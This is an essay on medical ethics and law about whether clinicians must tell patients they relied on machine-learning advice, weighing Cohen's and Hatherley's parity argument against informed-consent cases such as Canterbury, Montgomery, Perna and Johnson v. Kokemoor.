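# Whether Machine-Learning Advice Threatens Patient Autonomy More Than a Clinician's Training or Experience

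## Patient autonomy, informed consent and machine-learning advice

Machine-learning software derives its rules from data, and clinicians increasingly consult it when deciding what to recommend to a patient. Ethicists and lawyers disagree about whether the patient needs to know about its use. Some think the software is one more influence on a clinician's thinking, like a textbook or a memorable case. Others think it endangers the patient's ability to decide in a way those influences do not.

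In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the law professor I. Glenn Cohen imagines a man with prostate cancer. The man's two main options in the United States are active surveillance, which means monitoring the cancer and treating it only if it progresses, and radical prostatectomy, an operation to remove the prostate. His physician recommends the operation and spends considerable time explaining the steps of the surgery, the benefit of eliminating the tumour, and risks such as erectile dysfunction and urinary incontinence. She does not tell him that she reached her recommendation through a machine-learning system, which recommended surgery after analysing his age, the size of his tumour and other details in his electronic health record.

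By most measures this is a good consultation. The man knows what the surgeon will do and what could go wrong, but he lacks a fact about where the advice came from. Cohen asks whether the physician has secured informed consent, legally and ethically, and then asks the same about a case in which she overrules the system and doesn't tell him.

### Autonomy and the patient's own values

Patient autonomy is the patient's ability to decide about care with adequate understanding and without controlling interference. This definition follows Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* first appeared in 1979. Either condition can fail while the other holds. A patient under no pressure may agree to surgery without understanding that it could leave him incontinent. Another may understand everything about the surgery but agree only because his physician threatens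 to stop treating him.

Courts have recognised both conditions. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described true consent as "the informed exercise of a choice" and added that it must be free from imposition on the patient. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court drew on guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. The guidance allows a doctor to recommend the option she thinks best but forbids her to press the patient to accept it.

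A recommendation, even a firm one, is therefore compatible with autonomy, and nobody objects to the physician in the prostate case having a view. The disagreement is about whether the hidden source of her view undermines either condition. Much depends on how she uses the system, which the description of the case leaves open. If she weighs its output and makes up her own mind, the influence on the patient is hers, and he can question her about it. If she adopts the output automatically, he is responding to something he cannot see and has no occasion to challenge.

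A treatment decision has to reflect the patient's values as well as an understanding of the facts. In what is usually called shared decision-making, clinician and patient choose together, with the clinician contributing medical evidence and the patient contributing values and preferences. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) describes this process when a surgeon has a computed risk estimate. The surgeon first confirms that the estimate applies to this patient. She then gives the results as absolute frequencies over a stated period, with the uncertainty, and compares the options on the same outcomes. The patient says which outcomes matter most to him, such as survival, recovery time, function or quality of life.

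Two men of the same age with the same tumour might reasonably make different choices about surgery, because one cannot bear to live with an untreated cancer and the other dreads incontinence more than a somewhat higher chance of the disease spreading. More data about the tumour would not determine which of them should have the operation.

### What a clinician must disclose

A patient gives informed consent by authorising care after learning the information relevant to the decision. Informed consent is both an ethical requirement and a narrower legal doctrine. In the United States, according to Cohen, a patient who sues for lack of informed consent must show that the physician failed to disclose a specific risk that the governing standard required her to disclose, and that the risk then occurred. The patient must also show that he, or a prudent person in his position, would have decided differently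 with the information, and that no exception, such as an emergency, excused the physician from disclosing it. A man who recovers well from his prostatectomy and later learns about the software may feel wronged, perhaps rightly, but he would struggle to identify an injury he could sue over.

American states split roughly evenly between two standards for what a physician must disclose. The physician-based standard dates to the Kansas Supreme Court's 1960 decision in *Natanson v. Kline* and limits the duty to disclosures "which a reasonable medical practitioner would make" in similar circumstances. Three years later, in *Williams v. Menehan*, the court repeated the rule and treated the manner of disclosure as "primarily a question of medical judgment". On this view, disclosure is part of practising medicine, and other practitioners should judge how much is enough.

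*Canterbury* is the leading case for the patient-based standard. Jerry Canterbury was nineteen and had severe pain between his shoulder blades when his neurosurgeon, William Spence, recommended a laminectomy, which removes part of a vertebra. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence told her it was no more so than any other. He later testified that about one per cent of laminectomies can be expected to lead to paralysis, and that he thought it bad practice to mention this because it might deter patients from surgery they needed. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed. Within hours he was paralysed from the waist down, and he still needed crutches at the trial nine years later.

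The D.C. Circuit sent the case back for a new trial and rejected professional custom as the measure of disclosure. It doubted that physicians shared any real custom about what to tell patients. More fundamentally, it reasoned that if the choice of treatment belongs to the patient, physicians cannot have sole control over the information he needs to make it. The court replaced custom with a test of materiality, under which information is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it when deciding. It kept the test objective because a physician cannot know every private concern a patient might have, and it did not require "full" disclosure of every remote risk.

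The UK Supreme Court adopted the reasonable-person test in Mrs Montgomery's case and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would attach significance to it. Mrs Montgomery was diabetic, which gave her about a nine or ten per cent chance of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders stick during birth. Her obstetrician did not warn her, and testified that most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was against their interests. Both conditions of autonomy failed, because the doctor withheld information in order to steer the choice. The judges said that doctors cannot judge whether a risk is material by percentages alone, and that overwhelming a patient with technical detail does not fulfil the duty to inform.

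The UK Supreme Court distinguished between considering the options, which is a matter of the doctor's professional skill, and discussing them with the patient, where professional skill does not settle what the doctor must raise. This distinction is closely relevant to the prostate case because the physician uses the machine-learning system while considering the options. Someone could argue that the patient need not hear about the system because it is part of the physician's expertise, like everything else the physician draws on. An opponent could reply that the court refused to let expertise decide what gets discussed.

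The leading cases do not resolve this, because they concern risks and alternative treatments, and the source of a recommendation is not obviously either. Cohen quotes a broader 1985 formula from the Supreme Court of South Dakota, which refers to material "information", but he notes that most courts stay close to diagnosis, treatment, risks, benefits and alternatives. In some states the legal duty covers only surgery and other invasive procedures, so it would not apply to a physician who used software to choose a drug.

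### How a decision-support system works

A decision-support system informs a clinician, who still makes the recommendation. To build one for men with early prostate cancer, developers would collect records of past patients that pair inputs (age, tumour size, test results) with outcomes, such as whether the cancer spread within ten years. The program predicts each patient's outcome, compares the prediction with the recorded outcome, and adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, to reduce the difference. It repeats this until further adjustment brings little improvement. The developers then test it on patients whose records they did not use in training. Cohen calls this approach supervised learning, in contrast to unsupervised methods, which look for patterns or outliers in data without recorded answers. Many recent medical systems use deep learning, which arranges the parameters in a network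 of many layers, sometimes more than a hundred.

When a physician enters a new patient's details, a machine-learning system may return a prediction, such as a 12 per cent chance of spread within ten years, a classification, such as "high risk", or a recommendation, such as to operate. As Koliou and colleagues point out, an estimate of how a patient will fare does not identify the best treatment for him. To get from 12 per cent to "operate", somebody has to decide how much risk of spread justifies surgery, given the harm surgery may do to the patient. In the prostate case, the system returned a treatment plan, so the software had already taken that step before the physician saw the output.

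Some systems act without a clinician's judgement in between. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of IDx-DR, which examines images for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. It returns either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to screen again in twelve months, and no clinician has to interpret the image. Pruski (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, gives an example from treatment, ventilator software that adjusts, within limits, how a machine delivers breaths to a patient. The comparison with a clinician's training or experience applies less well to systems like these, because their output may not feed into any clinician's reasoning.

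The boundary between supporting a decision and making it is less clear than the examples suggest. Pruski draws it at "meaningful" human input rather than a token gesture, and a physician who signs off on every output without reading it contributes little to the decision. The same software could also count as decision support in one hospital and come close to deciding in another, depending on the rules around its use. Cohen observes that a hospital might present an output as information only, or might make it a default, so that a physician who disagrees must record her reasons or consult a colleague. An insurer might refuse to cover anything other than what the system recommended.

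Physicians can now also describe a case to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and ask for possible diagnoses or treatments. These models generate text from patterns learned from very large collections of writing. Koliou and colleagues warn against confusing them with clinical prediction models. A validated prediction model estimates a risk in a defined population, whereas a language model may produce a plausible-sounding percentage that isn't based on such an estimate, and may answer differently when the physician rewords the question. Still, when a language model suggests a diagnosis and the physician then makes up her own mind, the model is decision support in the same sense as the prostate system.

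Physicians now commonly use AI in practice, though much of that use does not involve choosing treatments. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72 per cent of responding US physicians reported using AI for at least one professional task. The association's headline figure of 81 per cent also counts physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39 per cent, while 17 per cent used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12 per cent in 2024.

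Summaries of research can also shape a recommendation, so the 17 per cent probably understates how often software influences one. Usage records are consistent with this. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, an October 2026 account of research published in *JAMA*, reports that 51.9 per cent of clinicians' queries to the AI platform OpenEvidence concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and a further 13.9 per cent concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty, where they are presumably least able to catch a bad answer.

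### Consent to treatment, to the machine's role and to the use of data

Koliou and colleagues separate three questions that people may have in mind when they speak of "consent to medical AI": whether the patient has validly consented to the treatment, whether the machine's role in producing the advice is material to his decision, and whether the hospital has lawful grounds to process his personal data.

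The answers can differ. The man with prostate cancer may understand all he needs to about the operation but know nothing about the system. The hospital's use of his record may also be lawful without his express permission. Pruski explains that the General Data Protection Regulation, which governs personal data in the UK and the European Union, generally forbids the processing of health data, with separate exceptions for diagnosis and care and for explicit consent. Legal permission to use the data does not settle what the physician should tell the patient. Even if he signed a data form, he would not learn from it that a program had recommended surgery.

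The dispute about autonomy is over the machine's role in the physician's recommendation. A patient who has no complaint about privacy and accepts the operation and its risks could still think that his physician should have told him how she came to recommend it. Cohen tentatively reads American law as not requiring her to do so in most cases. He reaches this view largely by comparing the machine-learning system with the other things that shape a physician's judgement.

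## The argument that a machine's output is one more input to clinical reasoning

Cohen suggests that a physician deciding which operation to recommend may be drawing on "vague memories from a medical school lecture", what other doctors did in such cases during her residency, the latest research in leading journals, and how her last thirty patients fared. She tells the patient almost none of this. Cohen thinks it beyond dispute that the omission does not violate informed consent law, and adds that most patients would find it odd if a physician did recite it. If a machine-learning output is one more item in this mix, she need not mention it either.

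### From a legal claim to an ethical one

Cohen's argument is about American law. He has no doubt that physicians may leave the familiar influences undisclosed, but his view about the machine is tentative and depends on preferring this comparison to rivals, such as one with a substitute surgeon. He also makes an exception. If a patient asks whether her physician relied on a machine-learning system and he falsely denies it, she might have a good legal claim, provided she can prove the rest of her case, though Cohen concedes that few patients will know to ask.

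Later in the same article, Cohen repeats the list in ethical terms. He writes that people do not ordinarily think a physician violates a patient's autonomy when she gives a recommendation without explaining how she reached it and waits for questions. He makes even this point conditional on the comparison being the right one.

The bioethicist Joshua Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, develops the comparison into a full ethical argument. He rejects what he calls the disclosure thesis, the claim that clinicians have an ethical obligation to tell patients when they use medical machine learning and are at fault if they don't. His argument is about obligation rather than what an ideal clinician would do, and in an interview on the AITEC Podcast, *When Your Doctor Uses AI*, he grants that there are many reasons to think disclosure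 would be good. He limits the argument to decision support and to "locked" systems, which stop learning before they reach the clinic.

Hatherley uses Cohen's list against two arguments. The materiality argument is that patients must be told about the software because it would bear on their decisions. Hatherley replies that the software plays a role like that of lectures, colleagues and journals, which are immaterial. The autonomy argument is that the software may bring in values the patient does not share. He points out that a textbook can do that too, for example by recommending tight control of blood sugar even though this causes more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. Clinicians also differ in their decision thresholds, the probabilities at which they diagnose an illness, yet nobody concludes that they must tell patients which textbooks they read.

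The list supports the reply about materiality better than the reply about autonomy. Common practice is some evidence that patients can decide well without hearing about textbooks, but much weaker evidence that textbooks leave autonomy unharmed, since people can get used to a harmful influence. Hatherley's comparison of the risks is also oddly worded. He doubts that textbooks and personal thresholds pose any greater risk to autonomy than the values in software, but his argument depends on the software posing no greater risk than they do. He presumably means that the risks are equal.

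### The premises and two different conclusions

Set out in steps, the parity argument is:

1. A machine-learning output plays the same role in clinical reasoning as a clinician's other inputs, such as remembered lectures, colleagues' habits, journal articles and recent patients.
2. Clinicians need not disclose those inputs to patients.
3. No relevant difference separates the output from those inputs.
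4. Therefore, clinicians need not disclose the output.

Premise 3 adds to premise 1, because two inputs can play the same role even when one is far more persuasive or far harder to question than the other.

The conclusion is about what clinicians must tell patients. The separate claim that a machine-learning output poses no greater threat to patient autonomy than a clinician's training or experience needs only premises 1 and 3. If clinicians ought to tell patients much more about their training, premise 2 would be false and the argument about disclosure would fail, but the claim about threats would be unaffected. That claim is only comparative, so it could be true even if software and training both seriously threatened autonomy.

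Whether software threatens a patient's autonomy and whether clinicians must disclose its use are separate questions. Suppose a hospital's admissions leaflet promises that staff will tell patients whenever software helps to form a recommendation. A surgeon reaches her own view, finds that the system agrees, and explains the options fairly. The software has not reduced the patient's ability to decide, but she must still tell him about it because the leaflet promised that staff would.

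Pruski similarly sees little new risk in present-day medical AI. But he thinks honesty may favour telling patients up front, for now, when a system contributes substantially to diagnosis or treatment, because patients do not yet expect its involvement and so will not think to ask. In *Materiality and practicality* (2024), a later reply to Hatherley, he adds that in a democracy the fact that most people want disclosure might alone be reason enough to require it.

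Suppose that a system for men with early prostate cancer never lists active surveillance among the options, and that a physician passes its list on unchanged. The patient chooses between surgery and radiotherapy without knowing that he could have the cancer monitored instead. His autonomy has suffered more than it would have with a physician who remembered her training properly. But his physician owed him the missing option. Telling him that a computer had helped to draw up the list would at best have prompted him to ask a useful question.

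Hatherley thinks many arguments for disclosure have this weakness. The wrong lies in using a poorly designed system or giving it too much weight, and requiring disclosure could let hospitals and developers shift the blame onto patients who agreed to its use. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) similarly argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that a patient's consent cannot make it acceptable to use a tool that the physician has credible reason to believe is faulty. They are surely right that disclosure does not repair a bad system, but that does not mean patients should be told nothing during the months a hospital may take to withdraw it.

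### Background influence, evidence or advice

Information can enter a physician's reasoning as a background influence, as evidence or as advice, but Premise 1 treats "input" as a single role. Background influences, such as memories of lectures and habits from residency, shape what occurs to her without her consulting them. Evidence is a finding she deliberately weighs, and advice is a view about what she should do. A journal article is evidence, or advice if it recommends a treatment. Unlike everything on Cohen's list, which is about patients in general, a machine-learning output is about the patient being treated.

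A machine's prediction, such as a 12 per cent chance that the cancer will spread within ten years, is most like a test result. The patient should probably hear the figure, because it describes a risk of leaving the cancer alone, and risks are the core of what physicians must disclose. Whether the physician should also tell him how she obtained it is a separate question. Pruski observes that hospitals do not tell patients whether a machine or a scientist analysed their blood. Surgeons do not seek consent for particular instruments, and anaesthetists do not declare every monitor they might use. Patients rely instead on accredited laboratories, licensed staff and regulated equipment.

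The ethicist Florian Funer (2022), in *Accuracy and Interpretability*, likewise places machine learning alongside laboratory medicine, imaging and consultations between professionals, all of which supported clinical decisions long before it. These comparisons, which are not on Cohen's list, support the parity argument. Funer holds that medical knowledge and machine-generated information "do not differ categorically", but that machine-generated information is only part of what physicians know. He thinks accuracy is enough for some decisions, while decisions that depend on values require more insight into how the output was produced.

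The parity argument is less secure for a recommendation to operate, which is closer to advice. Cohen imagines a young doctor who telephones his senior mentor about a difficult diagnosis. The mentor tells him that his instincts are all wrong. The young doctor gives way without quite understanding why, and presents the new diagnosis to the patient without mentioning the call. Cohen isn't sure whether the young doctor has failed in his duty to her, though he thinks it counts in the doctor's favour that he has good reason to trust the mentor.

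This hesitation is a problem for anyone who relies on the list, because Cohen is certain that physicians may keep quiet about their background influences but unsure about advice that settles the diagnosis. If outputs are like advice, the defender of parity has to include advice among the familiar inputs in premise 1, and then premise 2 is no longer obvious. A defender who compares the output to a lecture when defending silence, and to an expert colleague when defending reliance, is using two different comparisons in the same argument.

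A system's advice can also contradict the doctor's own judgement. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. A hypothetical system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the patient's experienced doctor favours close monitoring without treatment. Other writers have proposed that the doctor should defer, overrule the system or ask a second human. Pozzi and colleagues argue that none of these is right in every case, and that the right response depends on the kind of disagreement and the system's role in that clinic. A half-remembered lecture rarely conflicts with a doctor's judgement in this way, because it has already helped form that judgement.

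A patient in this position would hear one recommendation and never learn that there had been another. He could reasonably care about that, since clinical guidelines do not settle the choice in such cases. He could care just as much if the dissenting opinion had come from a colleague, so the case is a reason to tell patients about serious disagreement whether or not a machine was involved.

Hatherley defends premise 1 by arguing that decision-support systems only supply information for clinicians to consider. In the podcast interview, he compares a system's output to a colleague's input and to older decision-support software that clinicians have used for decades without telling patients. This defence describes proper use of the systems, and Hatherley treats giving a system too large a role as a fault in its own right. Premise 1 therefore fails for a physician who adopts each output automatically.

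### Whether it matters that an output is easy to mention

A physician could not list the lectures that have shaped her judgement, and she may be wrong about which ones did. But a machine's output is a discrete item, which many systems store in the patient's electronic record, and she could mention it in one sentence.

Whether a physician can identify an influence on her advice affects what she might have a duty to disclose. She cannot have a duty to disclose influences she cannot identify, and a disclosure that takes little effort needs less justification. But being able to identify the influence does not obviously affect the threat to autonomy. If an old lecture and a new output each push her equally hard towards surgery, they have the same effect on the advice the patient hears, whether or not she can name the cause. The lecture may even be worse, because nobody can go back and check it.

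The discreteness of a machine's output might matter to autonomy because a physician can only conceal what she knows about, and concealment can wrong a patient when mere silence does not. Hatherley quotes Frank Ursin and co-authors, who write that failing to disclose the use of a system "may amount to a form of deceit". But an article the physician read last night is also discrete, known to her and easy to mention, and nobody accuses her of deceit for leaving it out. To support the charge, a critic would need to show that the patient has a claim to hear about the output in particular, and the ease of mentioning it does not create one.

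Disclosure is quick only when it includes little detail. Cohen imagines a physician who tells patients that she consulted many inputs, including "recommendations of supervised and unsupervised machine learning". Saying this takes a few seconds but gives the patient nothing to use. To help him judge whether the software should make him more or less confident in the advice, she would have to explain what it did and how reliable it is, which Cohen calls a much larger undertaking.

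Machine outputs are also becoming harder to separate from the rest of clinical work. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) point out that a clinic may use a large language model simultaneously for documentation, information searches, risk assessments and lists of treatment options, which makes it hard to tell whether the model is participating in care or is background infrastructure. By the time a physician sees a patient on Thursday, the AI-written summary of new research she read on Monday has become one of her vague memories. Temsah and colleagues deny that autonomy gives patients an unrestricted right to determine which "cognitive aids" a clinician may use. But they want clinicians to say whether a language model is involved and what it does, and they compare its involvement with that of a trainee.

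### Telling patients more about human influences

Premise 2 rests largely on professional custom, which the court in *Canterbury* rejected as the measure of disclosure. The decision showed why custom is weak support, since physicians may have been telling patients too little. Parity requires only that physicians treat software and their other influences alike, which they could do by disclosing both.

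Hatherley's own evidence partly supports this reply. If clinicians diagnose the same illness at different thresholds, the advice a patient gets depends partly on which clinician he sees. A man with prostate cancer might well want to know that his surgeon trained in a department that operated on almost everyone with a tumour like his, and that a surgeon from another department would have suggested waiting.

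In *Transparency*, Howard Brody (1989) proposed a standard of consent under which the physician discloses the basis on which she chose the treatment and then answers the patient's questions until he is satisfied. In effect, she does her usual thinking aloud, in language he can follow. Cohen recognizes that a physician who didn't mention a machine-learning system would fail this standard, because the system's output is at least part of the basis for her recommendation. He replies that physicians already breach the standard constantly by not mentioning the colleagues and journals they consult, so adopting it would be more radical than it looks. He admits that this does not settle the question, since the present law may be wrong.

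In the AITEC Podcast interview, one of the hosts asks Hatherley why medicine should not accept that reform and disclose every influence, human or algorithmic. He answers that it would not benefit patients, because they would get more information than they could take in. Consent is meant to help patients understand, he argues, and disclosure can prevent that. He likens the result to lawyers drowning someone in paperwork. Spector-Bagdady and London report that consent forms have already become so long and complex that patients rarely read or understand them.

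The risk of overloading patients is a good reason not to tell them everything, but it does not justify leaving out any particular sentence, since a single sentence would not overwhelm anyone. A colleague suggested to Cohen that physicians ask patients whether they want to know how the recommendation came about, and explain further only to those who say yes. Cohen doubts that people can tell whether they want information before they know what it is, though he says the idea still interests him.

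Consent is meant to let a patient choose in line with his own values, and Spector-Bagdady and London argue that much of what happens in a hospital falls outside that purpose. Patients do not individually authorise how a hospital buys equipment or keeps its operating theatres sterile, and Spector-Bagdady and London put automated sepsis warnings in the same category. The patient needs the reasons for a recommendation, and he can usually have those without knowing how the clinician came to hold them. A surgeon who explains that removing the tumour offers the best chance of long survival, and what harm the operation could do, has given her reasons in full, and hearing about the lecture where she first learned them would not help the patient choose.

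Sometimes, however, a clinician's only reason is trust in the source. The young doctor who deferred to his mentor had no other reason for the diagnosis, and a physician who recommends surgery only because the system did is in the same position. Neither can honestly explain the recommendation without naming the source. A more defensible version of parity would let clinicians leave out any source whose reasons they can give as their own, but they should name any source they are simply trusting. Clinicians should then sometimes disclose the machine's output, under the same rule that applies to every other source.

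### Where a relevant difference might lie

Anyone who wants a special rule for software must reject premise 3. Hatherley calls the common error in arguments for disclosure "AI exceptionalism", which means treating machine learning as so new that existing principles no longer apply. Cohen similarly warns that singling out machine learning would not be neutral, and notes that legislators have often imposed special consent requirements for abortion to dissuade women from having one.

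Physicians and programs differ in many ways, but not every difference bears on patient autonomy or disclosure. When his interviewers suggest that human judgement draws on emotion, Hatherley agrees that people and machines differ greatly and asks what that has to do with telling the patient. A difference is relevant to autonomy if it leaves the patient understanding less or gives something else more control over the patient's choice. It is relevant to disclosure if it gives the patient a reason to want to know that a program was used.

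Four features of machine advice seem capable of meeting one or both of these tests. The first is opacity, since a physician may be able to explain her own reasoning but not how the system reached its answer. The second is built-in values, which a developer may have fixed for every patient before the consultation begins. The third is authority, since a physician may give a machine's advice more weight than a lecture or a run of recent cases, and so stop exercising the judgement on which the parity argument depends. The fourth is that the output is a prediction about this particular patient, who may find it harder to set aside than anything his physician learned from treating other people.

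## Other comparisons: a second clinician, a hidden interest, an inexperienced surgeon

A machine's output can be compared with things other than a half-remembered lecture. Cohen tries three other comparisons, drawn from American cases in which patients sued because someone else did the doctor's work without their knowledge, because the doctor had a hidden stake in the treatment, or because the surgeon had little or no experience of the operation. If one of these describes the machine better than the lecture does, the parity argument starts from the wrong comparison.

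### A clinician the patient did not choose

Thomas Perna saw a urologist, Michael Pirozzi, about kidney stones and signed a consent form that named Pirozzi as his surgeon. Two of Pirozzi's partners performed the operation on a day when Pirozzi was not on duty. Their group normally decided just before an operation who would perform it, and neither partner knew that the form named only Pirozzi. Perna learned who had operated when he returned to hospital with complications. His objection about consent was that he had agreed to have Pirozzi operate. He did not argue that anyone had hidden the risks, or that he would have refused the operation had he known more.

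The Supreme Court of New Jersey took this objection seriously in *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983). If Perna's account was true, the two partners had committed battery, which means touching someone without permission, "even if performed skillfully and to the benefit of the patient". Pirozzi had instead broken his agreement to operate and his fiduciary duty, the duty to act loyally for someone who relies on him. The court did not object to shared care itself. A group could tell patients that any member might operate, and a patient could agree to surgery by a supervised resident, a doctor still in specialist training.

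In 2017, the Supreme Court of Oklahoma reached a similar result for different reasons in *Hurley v. Kirk*. Dana Hurley's gynaecologist, Mary Kirk, removed her uterus by keyhole surgery with the help of Art Bowen, a surgical technician and practical nurse. Bowen cut and cauterised tissue on the right side and Kirk did the same on the left. One of them perforated Hurley's ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney. The consent form had a blank space where it should have named the people who would perform significant surgical tasks. Kirk and Bowen described him as "an extension of Physician's hands". The court held that a physician must tell the patient who will perform significant portions of the surgery. It treated this as part of the duty to disclose material risks, because handing the work to a non-doctor could make injury more likely.

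*Perna* rested on the patient's control over his own body, whatever the risk, while *Hurley* rested on the concern that a helper's involvement might raise the risk. Neither principle applies easily to software that recommends an operation. The software doesn't touch the patient, so there is no battery, and it may lower the risk, which is usually why a hospital wants it. The claim against Pirozzi himself applies better, because a patient can choose a doctor for her judgement as well as her surgical skill.

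Cohen tests that thought with an invented case. A patient goes to see Dr House, a renowned diagnostician, but one of House's junior colleagues makes the diagnosis and nobody tells the patient. Cohen thinks the patient might have a claim for lack of informed consent, at least in states that do not confine the doctrine to surgery, though he admits that House's fame strengthens the intuition. He then imagines a more extreme case, in which a urologist makes diagnostic recommendations about breast cancer without the patient's knowledge.

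Cohen worries that these examples seem wrong for another reason. A urologist who diagnoses breast cancer is probably practising bad medicine, and telling the patient would not change that. To separate poor care from the failure to tell the patient, Cohen supposes that this urologist meets the proper standard of care. He is not sure that the sense of wrongdoing then goes away. The ruling in *Perna* gives him some support, since the partners' skill would have been no defence.

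But if the quality of the work is the same, the remaining objection is mostly that an expectation was broken, because the patient went to House for House's opinion. Few people expect an ordinary physician to consult nobody, and Cohen himself suspects that patients expect exclusivity more from a surgeon than from someone forming a recommendation. Patients who hear a recommendation can also question it, seek a second opinion or refuse, none of which they can do under anaesthetic when surgeons change places.

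The comparison becomes stronger the more automatically the physician adopts the output. If House reads the junior's notes, examines the patient himself and agrees, the patient has received what he came for. If House signs the notes unread, the patient has received the junior's judgement under House's name. Similarly, a physician who passes on whatever the software recommends gives the patient the software's output under her own name. She may have a legal reason to do so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI could face a greater risk of losing a malpractice suit.

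A physician's training cannot replace her judgement in this way, because it is part of how she judges. Software can, and this threatens the patient's autonomy in a way that her training does not, because he believes he is relying on her assessment of his case when she hasn't made one. But a junior colleague's judgement could also replace hers without the patient's knowledge and cause the same harm, so the harm comes from the hidden substitution rather than from the use of software.

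In a later New Jersey case, *Howard v. University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey* (2002), a surgeon had allegedly misrepresented his experience and credentials but had performed the operation himself. The court found *Perna* unhelpful because nobody had operated in his place. It cited *Surgery by an Unauthorized Surgeon as a Battery* (Lundmark 1996), which defines "ghost surgery" as surgery by a surgeon to whom the patient has not consented. A physician who consults a program and then reaches her own view is similarly still doing her own work, so the comparison with *Perna* does not extend to her.

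A patient who wants an unaided opinion could ask for one. In *Dingle v. Belin* (2000), the Court of Appeals of Maryland held that a patient may be able to sue for breach of contract if a surgeon does not operate in the manner they agreed. By the same reasoning, a physician who promises not to use the software should keep that promise, just as she should keep a promise not to discuss the case with a particular colleague.

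### A hidden interest

*Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), decided by the Supreme Court of California, concerned an undisclosed motive. John Moore's physician removed his spleen without telling Moore that he planned to use its white blood cells to develop a cell line, a population of cells that can be kept growing in a laboratory. The court held that physicians must disclose research or economic interests that are unrelated to the patient's health and may affect their professional judgement. It reasoned that a physician with such an interest may be tempted to order a procedure that does the patient little or no good. The patient did not have to show that the interest had influenced the physician, because a reasonable patient would want to know that it might.

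Cohen finds the comparison with *Moore* forced, even though *Moore*, unlike the surgical cases, concerns what influences a physician's advice. A financial motive corrupts a physician's reasoning, whereas software replaces or supplements it with a different kind of reasoning. The motive in *Moore* also had nothing to do with the patient's health, while hospitals ideally adopt machine learning to improve patients' health.

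The comparison to a hidden interest fits much better when a hospital adopts a system to save money. Cohen imagines a hospital doing this after a study finds that the system makes no difference to care, helps some patients and harms others, or makes care so slightly worse that the savings justify it. He likens this to managed care, in which American insurers gave physicians financial incentives to limit treatment. LSU's *Financial Conflicts of Interest*, a legal text, says that incentives to deny patients necessary care defeat informed consent, because patients who never hear of the alternatives cannot complain about being refused them. American courts have allowed a few informed consent claims over undisclosed financial interests. In 1997, a Minnesota appeals court wrote that an undisclosed kickback scheme "presents a classic informed consent issue". Cohen cautions that this line of cases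 never fully developed.

Suppose a hospital's system for advising on prostate cancer favours active surveillance because surveillance is cheaper. The patient may understand both options, but the hospital is using his physician's advice to steer him for its own purposes. This threatens the other half of autonomy, freedom from controlling interference. To protect himself, he needs to know that the hospital saves money if he chooses surveillance. He would need the same warning if the hospital had written its preference into a paper protocol.

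Software makes a hidden interest easier to miss. Moore's physician knew his own plans, but a physician using a system that her hospital bought may not know why the hospital chose it, so the hospital is better placed to disclose the reason. But not every saving needs to be disclosed. Cohen describes a hospital that chooses a system that improves care and cuts costs, and rejects two rivals partly because they save less. Much hospital purchasing must look like this, and it is hard to see how a patient would use the information.

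### An inexperienced surgeon

Before Richard Kokemoor, a neurosurgeon, operated on Donna Johnson's brain aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), she asked him about his experience. According to the trial record, he told her he had operated on comparable aneurysms "dozens" of times. In fact, hers was a more difficult type than those he had operated on. The operation left her quadriplegic.

The Wisconsin Court of Appeals, in *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1994), recorded trial evidence that the risk of a bad outcome was about 10 per cent with a master surgeon, 15 per cent on average, and 20 to 30 per cent with Kokemoor. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), held that a reasonable person in Johnson's position would have considered Kokemoor's experience material. According to an annotation to the Wisconsin Statutes, a court may admit statistics on relative risk when physicians' success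 rates differ substantially and a reasonable person would consider the difference material.

This ruling is a problem for the parity argument's second premise, whether or not inexperience resembles software. A physician's experience is one of the familiar influences that supposedly need no disclosure, but the court held that a patient could be entitled to hear about it. However, Cohen's list includes the last thirty patients because they affect what a physician recommends, whereas Kokemoor's inexperience affected how likely he was to injure someone. The decision therefore supports disclosing experience when it substantially changes the patient's chances of a good outcome. That could include a physician whose diagnoses are much less accurate than her colleagues', but it would not require every physician to describe her residency.

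Cohen, relying on a survey by the law professor Nadia Sawicki, reports that a substantial majority of American courts instead regard only information about the procedure itself as material. At least one court rejected a consent claim from a patient who had asked about her surgeon's qualifications and been misled, though it suggested that she might sue for fraud. The Iowa Supreme Court has since sided with Wisconsin. In *Andersen v. Khanna* (2018), it allowed a family to pursue a claim that a surgeon should have disclosed his inexperience. He had performed a Bentall procedure, a complicated heart operation, with no experience or training in the version he used. His patient fell into a coma and later needed a heart transplant.

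The majority rule limits what patients can sue for, but it does not show that they have understood enough to choose. Johnson believed her surgeon had ample experience of operations like hers, and she would have been just as mistaken in a state whose courts would have rejected her claim.

Cohen applies the comparison to software that enables an ordinary physician to perform like a specialist. One might argue that she is unqualified without the software and so must disclose that she relies on it. He thinks the resemblance is weak, and a possible reason lies in the figures from Johnson's case. Johnson needed to know that her surgeon carried a higher risk, but software that brings a physician's error rate down to a specialist's removes the extra risk. On this reasoning, a physician who refuses to use a system that would halve her errors has more to disclose than one who uses it.

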